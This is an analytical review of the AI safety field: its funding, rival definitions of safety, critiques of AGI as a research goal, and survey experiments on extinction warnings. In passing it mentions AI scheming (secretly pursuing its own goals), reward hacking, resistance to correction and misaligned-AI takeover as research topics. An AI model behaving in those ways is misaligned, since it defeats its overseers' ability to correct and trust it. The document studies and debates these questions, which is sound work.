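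Most of the researchers surveyed were probably not members of the community, but they had no established method for estimating the odds of extinction. After a few citations, the guesses they made to answer a questionnaire become a reason for treating extinction as the main question. Hendrix recalls that US Senator Chuck Schumer also asked each guest at a forum on AI for their p(doom). A guest who worried most about fraud would have had to change the subject to say so. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name any worry they liked, very few chose extinction. Still, forecasting has an advantage over ordinary punditry, because a person who publishes a number can be publicly shown to be wrong.

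Research papers turn thought experiments into laboratory work. In the best known of these thought experiments, which Bostrom popularised in 2003, someone tells a very capable machine to make paperclips, and it uses up everything within reach, people included. The machine is not malicious, only indifferent. It is hard to experiment on such a scenario. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of 2016, made the worry practical by breaking it into five problems:

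- negative side effects, where a system damages something its instructions did not mention;
- reward hacking, where it earns its reward without doing the intended task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot easily check;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors;
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

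A student can study any item on the list using a small model without first deciding whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so people who did not share the founders' fears could join the field. Within the community, though, researchers often treat a small failure as an early version of a much larger one. They then no longer need to defend existential risk in each paper, because it is the reason for doing the experiment.

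The reading is sometimes right, but it can also mislead. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who compare current work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach apes language some fifty years ago. Researchers who hoped apes could talk tended to see sentences in ambiguous gestures. The team thinks worried safety researchers may be "naturally prone to over-interpret" what models do, particularly because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. The team takes scheming seriously and wants better experiments on it.

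Prize competitions bring in people whom the careers advice and the forums have missed. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy divided $225,000 among six essays in a contest seeking considerations that might change its views on AI timelines and AI risk. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page describes it as the spiritual successor to a competition that Bankman-Fried's fund had planned. Few foundations pay strangers to challenge their views, and the contest is good evidence that the community does sometimes invite criticism. Still, the sponsor chose the topic. Entrants could argue that AGI was further off or less dangerous than the foundation believed, but an essay arguing that the foundation should care more about surveillance would have been outside the contest's scope.

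### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's best-known funder. According to Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient, the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The recipients include universities and individual researchers as well as non-profits. Interest in joining the field has grown even faster than the funding. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it now rejects nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard does.

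The field was much smaller a few years ago. *July 2021*, a report by the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), lists grants of $982,469 to 18 recipients, an average of about $55,000 each. The managers included two safety researchers, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, and the fund had received $675,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Government science agencies also ask researchers to judge one another's proposals, but in a large discipline the judge and the applicant may be strangers. That is much less likely in a field whose members live in the same few cities, and sometimes in the same houses.

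Ahmed complains that some forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, and wants the kind of disclosure people now expect of tobacco-funded research. Some funders already publish a good deal. The fund's report, for example, names its managers and gives exact sums. But policymakers often don't know who paid for the studies they read.

*Epistemics part 1 introduction*, from a blog critical of effective altruism, argues that large donations distort research in at least three ways. Two of these are that they buy markers of prestige, such as institutes at leading universities and symposia at major conferences, and that they push topics higher up the agenda than scholars would have ranked them. Both effects are plausible, but the argument assumes that scholars had ranked the topics well beforehand, which the donors disputed. Federal agencies in the United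 States have shown little interest in alignment research, so much of it would not exist without private donors. That doesn't settle whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

The researchers who depend on these donors know how vulnerable this makes them. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the results of a 2026 essay prize, one writer compares people like themselves to artists living on patronage and advises readers to learn how patrons think because many new ones are about to appear.

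### Two reviews, two literatures

Two teams searched the same two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and reached very different conclusions about how prominent existential risk is in published work on AI safety. One might expect it to dominate that work if it is this community's shared starting point.

Bareis and colleagues searched on 27 September 2024 for papers that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that discuss rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, or 188 after removing duplicates. They cut these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper in the final set.

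Many of these papers define dangerous AI by its inner life. One author defines intelligent machines as sentient. Another expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", and a third divides the future into the periods before and after machines become conscious. Some authors use "autonomy" to mean self-awareness, not merely the ability to operate without supervision. The reviewers also found growth models that assume ever faster progress, and speculative calculations of the point at which catastrophe becomes unavoidable, often with little support. Few authors discussed who owns the computers and data centres, or how much power technology companies already have.

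This account damages those papers more than it damages the community that Ahmed studied. Bostrom's paperclip machine needs only a goal and the ability to pursue it, not consciousness or a fear of death, so refuting machine sentience does not refute the argument that most safety researchers rely on. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected rigorous scrutiny there, though they acknowledged that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their sample leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, along with everything published since September 2024. All 81 papers had also passed peer review, which is awkward for people who want the field to submit to it.

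Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for safety research in general. They searched databases for terms for AI and machine learning combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed the citations around 11 influential papers. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through citations, and kept 383 of the total. Their search closed on 1 November 2023.

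Most of the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found were about engineering problems. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, meaning bad data that causes a system to make mistakes. Others deal with attackers who alter an image so that a model misreads it, or with keeping a learning robot within safe limits. The rarest of their eight types of risk is "undesirable behaviour", which is close to what the founders of the field feared most. It includes research on corrigibility, meaning whether an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. They conclude that AI safety is continuous with the older work of making aircraft and medicines safe, and that presenting it as a campaign against extinction drives away people who would otherwise help.

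The search terms account for part of this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it brings in papers by many engineers who have never heard of effective altruism. The two authors discarded papers without a clearly stated safety motive, but they acknowledge that they also left out the forums and most preprints. Together, the two reviews suggest that "AI safety" names at least two bodies of work: a large, technical one that is mostly not about existential risk, and a smaller one that politicians know much better.

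### What counts as safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field works with a narrower concept of AI safety than many of its researchers would endorse if asked. Under the broader definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, misinformation or the concentration of power plainly fits this definition, but members of the field often treat it as marginal to safety or as no part of it.

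The boundaries of a discipline affect policy because they help determine who counts as an expert. A minister who wants advice on "AI safety" will probably invite people from organisations with those words in their names. If these people specialise in catastrophic risks, the minister may hear nothing about a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off benefits, even though none of them has argued that it is unimportant.

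*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly objects that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for people arrested because of it. The paper objects equally to calling the rival camp "ethics", since a belief in duties to future generations is itself an ethical view. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines the same narrow concept of safety in the frameworks where AI companies say which dangerous capabilities will oblige them to act. It argues that the logic of these frameworks excludes harms to Black people, so no amount of such harm would trigger a response.

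Governments have used both meanings of safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination among the harms a safe system must avoid, with a California bill mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and still fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. This looseness helps politicians build coalitions, but it also lets a specialist in one kind of harm speak with authority about all of them.

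Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social harms and catastrophic harms to work together much more, and to judge each project by how much harm it might prevent. But specialisation is useful too. Cancer researchers do not neglect health by ignoring road accidents, and a field responsible for every harm from AI might lose the focus that produced its best work. The narrow use of "AI safety" would do less damage if more specialists called their subject catastrophic risk, as some already do.

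### What insularity protects, and what it costs

Until quite recently, most academics regarded worries about AI and extinction as "very fringe", the AI researcher David Krueger told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the feeling to the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who wanted to write a thesis on the subject in 2012 would have needed a supervisor, reviewers and a grant committee, and nearly all of them would have thought it eccentric. The AI safety community supplied substitutes for all of them. By the autumn of 2026, more than half of surveyed AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. The community's members were right that the question deserved early attention, which is a considerable achievement even if their answer proves wrong.

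Their other defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers of all views now post preprints for the same reason, and peer review in computer science is often poor. It would therefore be unfair to hold the forums to a standard that the rest of the discipline has largely abandoned.

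People outside the community can at least read a preprint and recognise its methods. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. Some said they were too busy, some didn't know how to write such papers, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer is the most worrying, because people who already agree are the least likely to notice a shared mistake. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community keep reinventing existing methods. *Mind the Gap!*, which includes a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers work mostly within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two.

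Some of the sharpest complaints come from inside the community. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that many of the people who run student groups and retreats are not AI experts and, because they want to recruit, have little incentive to check whether their arguments are sound. *Now What*, on LessWrong, makes fun of the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", by which a person who brings in two others like themselves has doubled their impact, since nobody would do any research if everyone reasoned that way. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes almost the reverse complaint, that the culture celebrates lone thinkers and gives too little credit to people who build organisations.

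McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found disagreement about the field's central beliefs. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to such views was stronger than McLean had expected. So few interviews cannot show how common dissent is, but they do show that a person can accept the importance of AI risk without accepting the standard story about it. Ahmed later interviewed people working on alignment and found that most were very earnest and that not all called themselves effective altruists or longtermists.

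Reformers want to keep the speed while letting more people check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation, and proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their data and other materials, and to disclose what they found when they tried to make a system fail. A sceptic at another university could then test a result without first earning the trust of the people who produced it.

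## What does making AGI the goal do to AI research and policy?

The largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, even though researchers still disagree about how dangerous it would be. OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda in June with its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Critics argue that such a vague goal does harm before anyone reaches it, by drawing researchers towards badly chosen problems and letting companies and governments justify decisions by appealing to a benefit that nobody can check.

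### One program, several verdicts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition does not specify whether this includes physical work. If it does, software that outperforms every lawyer and accountant but cannot lift a patient or wire a house might not qualify as AGI.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used a different test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This figure depended on what the investors had negotiated, not on intelligence. If they had settled for half as much, the threshold would have been $50 billion. Profits also depend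 on competition. A system could outperform people at most work and still be unable to earn $100 billion because rivals sold equally good ones at cost, while a much weaker product might earn that much if enough people subscribed.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, meant systems that could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that intelligence is meaningless without a particular domain in which to judge it. Grba attributes the variety to the lack of an agreed understanding of intelligence.

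People would disagree about whether a program is AGI if it does almost all office work better than experienced professionals but has no body and has several equally good competitors.

| Definition | Requirement | Is the program AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Only if office work makes up most of it |
| Microsoft agreement, as reported in 2024 | Can generate about $100 billion in profit | Perhaps not, because competition holds down its price |
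| Steve Wozniak, 2010 | Goes into an average American home and makes a cup of coffee | No |
| Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, 2023 | Beats the smartest people at all cognitive skills | No |
| François Chollet, 2024 | Nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI | Unclear until people run out of ideas for tests |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023 | Scores on many separate scales | There is no single pass mark |

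### What happened to OpenAI's two definitions

The Microsoft definition had legal force. For years, achieving AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to resist. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration.

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its own licence would run through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison reached the same conclusion.

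OpenAI's charter still contained its original definition of AGI in June 2026, but the company's leaders have used the term more loosely. In the summer of 2025, Altman called it "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the new Microsoft deal, restates the company's mission without saying what AGI means. Windows Central quotes Altman saying on a podcast that "we never defined that", although the charter did.

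When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which differs from the definition in its charter. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to make the claim and Microsoft a financial reason to contest it, but by September 2026 nobody had to check it.

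One of OpenAI's promises still depends on what "AGI" means. Its charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody outside OpenAI can say when that duty would begin or whether it has already lapsed.

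### A goal that outranks other goals

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning that the goal is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else by default. As an example, it cited Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate. Schmidt argued that building more data centres is worthwhile because people are badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it.

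Anyone who proposes an ordinary technical remedy, such as capturing carbon from power stations, has to say how it works, how much carbon it removes and at what price. Nobody can give such figures for AGI. In a fair comparison this would count against AGI, but its promised benefit is unlimited and so outweighs any limited one, as in Pascal's wager.

The institute thinks the idea also protects today's products from criticism. If a critic objects that language models invent facts, an enthusiast can answer that AGI will be a new kind of system without this fault. The belief that some company will build AGI whatever happens gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI their citizens already use. Engineers come to count as experts on hospitals and schools, while nurses and parents, who know those places, struggle to influence decisions about them. As a warning, the institute cites a paper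 in *Nature* that reported more than forty new materials from an automated laboratory. Two materials chemists then criticised the paper for missing systematic errors. The case is a good reason to have specialists check AI's work, but it isn't evidence that belief in AGI caused the mistake.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI helped motivate two American policies, a huge AI infrastructure programme called Stargate and a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had passed. The evidence is better for Stargate. At its launch, the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside President Trump and announced that AGI was "coming very, very soon". They cite no legislator who gave AGI as a reason for the moratorium, and Congress has often limited state regulation of industries that made no comparable promises.

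### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues, including researchers at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, argue that making AGI the goal worsens six "traps" in science that existed before the talk of AGI.

They call one problem an illusion of consensus. Because everyone uses the term AGI, people assume that researchers want the same thing, and nobody debates what they should want. They don't object to disagreement itself. Scholars have disputed the meaning of privacy for decades, and the dispute has helped the concept adapt to new technology.

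Vagueness also makes bad science easier. If researchers never specify what result would count against a claim, no one can refute it. One team described a model as showing "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context, though this may have little to do with human imagination. Machine learning researchers also tend to explore first and then present what they found as if they had set out to test it. This is easier when the goal is so vague that almost any result counts as progress.

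Another trap is treating a choice of values as a technical matter. Defining intelligence, like defining health, means deciding which abilities are worth having. If the definition is based on economic value, as OpenAI's definition of AGI is, abilities that nobody pays for hardly count.

The team uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where luck or money selects a goal that has little merit. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that could do many calculations at once happened to be available. Today researchers compete for top scores on popular tests because high scores bring prestige and funding, even though a model may have seen the answers during training.

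"Generality debt" is modelled on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody will have to fix later. Developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it should do and for whom. The team lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can perform and its ability to surprise people, and notes that most papers never choose one. Testing suffers because a universal system has no normal operating conditions, whereas engineers can test a bridge under the traffic it will carry.

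The sixth trap is exclusion. The people AI affects and specialists in other disciplines seldom help set its goals. The cost of computing adds to this exclusion, because only a few companies can afford to pursue AGI as they have defined it.

The team sensibly recommends more goals, and more specific ones, chosen by a wider group of people. But the paper argues from examples and earlier studies and doesn't measure how much the goal of AGI made any of the traps worse. Researchers chased test scores long before companies talked about AGI. The history of deep learning also complicates the critics' case. The field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from explicit rules, but this general method turned out to work even though many researchers had dismissed it. The team concludes that funders should support many approaches at once,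 though someone at OpenAI might reply that funders should have backed the general method sooner.

### How uncertainty attracts money and support

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how vagueness, normally a handicap in seeking investment, can become an advantage. In ordinary hype, promoters promise a great deal, investors rush in, and the product soon either works or disappoints. Everyone can tell if a narrowly defined product such as insulin fails. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can test it now.

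The paper finds nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A health minister can expect cures from AGI and a general can expect weapons, and neither has to be disappointed as long as the term covers both. Predicted dates have a similar effect, because they are near enough to justify spending money now but far enough away that nobody has to deliver AGI yet.

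Venture capitalists, who back risky young companies hoping for a few enormous successes, have a particular reason to like wide uncertainty, because they can lose only what they put in. Suppose a $1 billion stake in an ordinary company is equally likely to end up worth $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion. Its average value is $1 billion, which is what it cost. If a $1 billion stake in an AGI company has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $40 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, its average value is $2 billion (0.05 × $40 billion), although the investor will probably lose everything. A $40 billion payoff is easier to believe in when people can freely imagine what AGI would be worth.

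Something similar may apply to politicians. If a minister supports AGI and is wrong, the government has wasted some money, as have many others, but ignoring it could mean missing the most important technology of the century. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that the same companies describe both the paradise and the catastrophe, and so present themselves as best placed to manage either.

This account of the incentives is plausible, but it rests on selected statements by industry leaders and doesn't examine how any investor or minister made a decision. ChatGPT's extreme popularity gave many investors a more ordinary reason to put money into OpenAI after 2022. The paper is also careless in places, dating the pause letter of March 2023 to six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. And some AGI forecasts are easier to test than the theory implies. In 2011 Shane Legg, the co-founder of DeepMind,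 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and anyone who settles on a definition will soon be able to check whether it arrived by then.

### Four governments and one future

Governments were describing AI as inevitable before AGI became a common slogan. *Talking AI into Being* (2021), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and massive disruption, and supported this claim by appealing to a proud national past and to competition from abroad. National leaders then offered to guide their countries through it. The governments differed mainly in the future they hoped for.

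Bareis and Katzenbach regard these documents as sociotechnical imaginaries, meaning shared and institutionally supported pictures of the future that a technology should bring. Their lock-in argument starts from a government's ability to fund the future it pictures. When a government declares that AI will transform the economy and funds laboratories, data centres and university posts on that basis, the declaration helps bring about the transformation. The people who hold those posts and run the funded companies then have a stake in the plan, which makes it harder for the next government to change course.

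The comparison doesn't show that the four governments would have spent less if they had described AI as optional. It also doesn't show that a better plan became too expensive to pursue, and lock-in is harmless if the original plan was good.

### The case for a broad target

Governments usually regulate products by use. A medicines agency examines diagnostic software, for instance, and a banking regulator examines credit scoring. This works well when the maker knows what the product is for, but a general model may have abilities that no regulator was looking for. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that it also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which an earlier OpenAI model scored 78.5%. An education ministry that approved the model as a mathematics tutor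 would have had no reason to ask about hacking.

This is the best reason for governments to think about general capability as well as particular applications. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, because "their capabilities may be novel, their risks less understood". But tests only show what a finished model can do, and governments need years to recruit experts and build secure facilities. A broad idea of what future models might be able to do could help governments start before the first dangerous one exists.

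A vague idea can still be useful, as privacy is. Defenders of AGI as a goal can also improve its definition. Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 to grade AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this avoids some of the traps they identify, and that they cannot rule out better versions. They still reject AGI as a goal because people like it for offering one grand vision, and because no definition can remove the word's utopian and apocalyptic associations.

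The defence is a better argument for preparing for AGI than for pursuing it. Microsoft would apply its tests to frontier models, so no official would need to decide whether a model was AGI. Grades have the same advantage, since a regulator can attach a duty to each one without having to announce that a threshold has been crossed.

### What rapid progress has changed

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 84% thought that the neural networks behind large models were not enough to achieve it. AI Now cited both figures to challenge the companies' promises.

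The survey records what researchers believed in early 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It had also scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to a reasoning test that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had described as unsolved in January 2025. The 76% may still have been right, depending on what they meant by AGI. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment as well as to larger-scale training, so people who doubted that scale alone would be enough may have been right. But anyone who took the survey as a sign that broadly capable AI was far off was wrong.

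Recent progress in AI has weakened several of the critics' other claims. AI Now objected that tests such as FrontierMath measure only the ability to answer closed-ended questions. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but AI has since produced new mathematics by working on open problems, which have no answer key. Those results are also hard to reconcile with the view, which AI Now endorsed, that AI can only remix what people have made. AI Now also compared the pursuit of AGI with the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on AI in the 1980s and failed after relying on more data and computing power. This time, the same approach has worked. Belsunces Gonçalves called AGI "almost entirely speculative", but one model can now do advanced mathematics, write software and break into computer systems, whether or not people call it AGI.

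The criticism that AGI is vaguely defined has become stronger. Brockman says that AGI has arrived, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that users may decide for themselves whether Astra meets the definition. In November Altman told a conference that no clear line separates a world without AGI from a world with it. A clip of the remark then spread as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If people cannot agree whether AGI exists even with the most capable models available, a law that took effect on its arrival would be unworkable.

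The complaint about neglected goals also still holds, though in a weaker form. A hospital can't learn from a high score in mathematics whether the model will help its patients, and somebody still has to choose that goal and test for it. But general models can now do many specialised jobs that once needed their own research programmes, so the pursuit of generality may have set back other goals less than the critics feared.

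Very capable general systems have proved possible, but that doesn't mean companies had to build them, or build them this quickly. At the same conference, Altman said OpenAI could have gone further in using AI to improve AI, but had chosen to slow down because it could not yet guarantee safety.

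## How do extinction warnings change public opinion?

Most people learn about the danger of extinction from AI through the news. Warnings could make them worry less about present harms, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, or move them to act, for instance by signing a petition or changing their vote. Either effect would matter to governments. Researchers have tested the first in careful experiments. The evidence on the second is less complete, but a warning from a departing Anthropic researcher provided an unplanned test in the autumn of 2026, when it spread to millions of people overnight.

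### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected data, which makes it hard to present a striking result afterwards as one they had predicted.

Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in the content they read.

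The main question in the first study, on 1 February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be. In the second study, on 21 May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third study, on 13 June, used all three measures (capability, likelihood and impact) with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

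The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
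| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had affected nothing, 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four significant results by chance, on average (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Adjusted P values correct for this by making it harder for each result to count as significant. The simplest method multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so with ten tests, 0.03 becomes 0.30. Other methods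 are less strict.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, although only one remained significant after adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

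The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold to justify dismissing the result on that basis alone. A better reason to doubt it is that Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's estimate of +0.11 (P = 0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and everyone rated all the statements instead of one chosen at random, so a real effect among British readers remains possible.

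In Study 3, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring system. Perhaps the scale did not go high enough to show the difference, or perhaps participants did not take extinction literally. Either way, the impact ratings may not reflect how people compare the two dangers.

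The experiments also have limits that statistical adjustment can't fix. Participants read five headlines once, in 2024, and answered questions straight away, whereas real news coverage can go on for months. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, an online survey panel, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology, but the samples were not random in either country. Most importantly, participants could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited budgets. The results are good evidence that extinction warnings do not make ordinary people care less about present harms, but they are not evidence about agendas or spending, where attention to one danger is more likely to come at the expense of another.

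Survey results are consistent with the experiments. The British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, amid many newspaper stories about threats to the human race. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that week that only 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society, and both figures were almost unchanged from an earlier survey. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Extinction warnings were common throughout those two years, but people still became more worried about work.

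### Which messages make people want to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would get people to act, for example by writing to a member of Congress, and not just worry. They are campaigners, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI regulation. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they advise others who share that belief to talk about something other than extinction.

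They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The average participant saw each message three or four times. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales, this method forces people to choose between messages.

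Of the six themes, existential risk scored lowest overall and jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from message to message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues call it the weakest theme across all demographics in their abstract.

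They propose three psychological barriers to explain why talk of extinction fails.

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of their own mortality make people defensive. They cling to the views they already hold and avoid or reject the message.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** People tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and few people would guess so high a figure. A forecast of AI that speeds up its own development may therefore feel unrealistic.
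- **Lack of personal reference points.** People remember and respond to information that they can connect with their own lives. Nobody has lived through a takeover by machines, but every parent can imagine losing a child.

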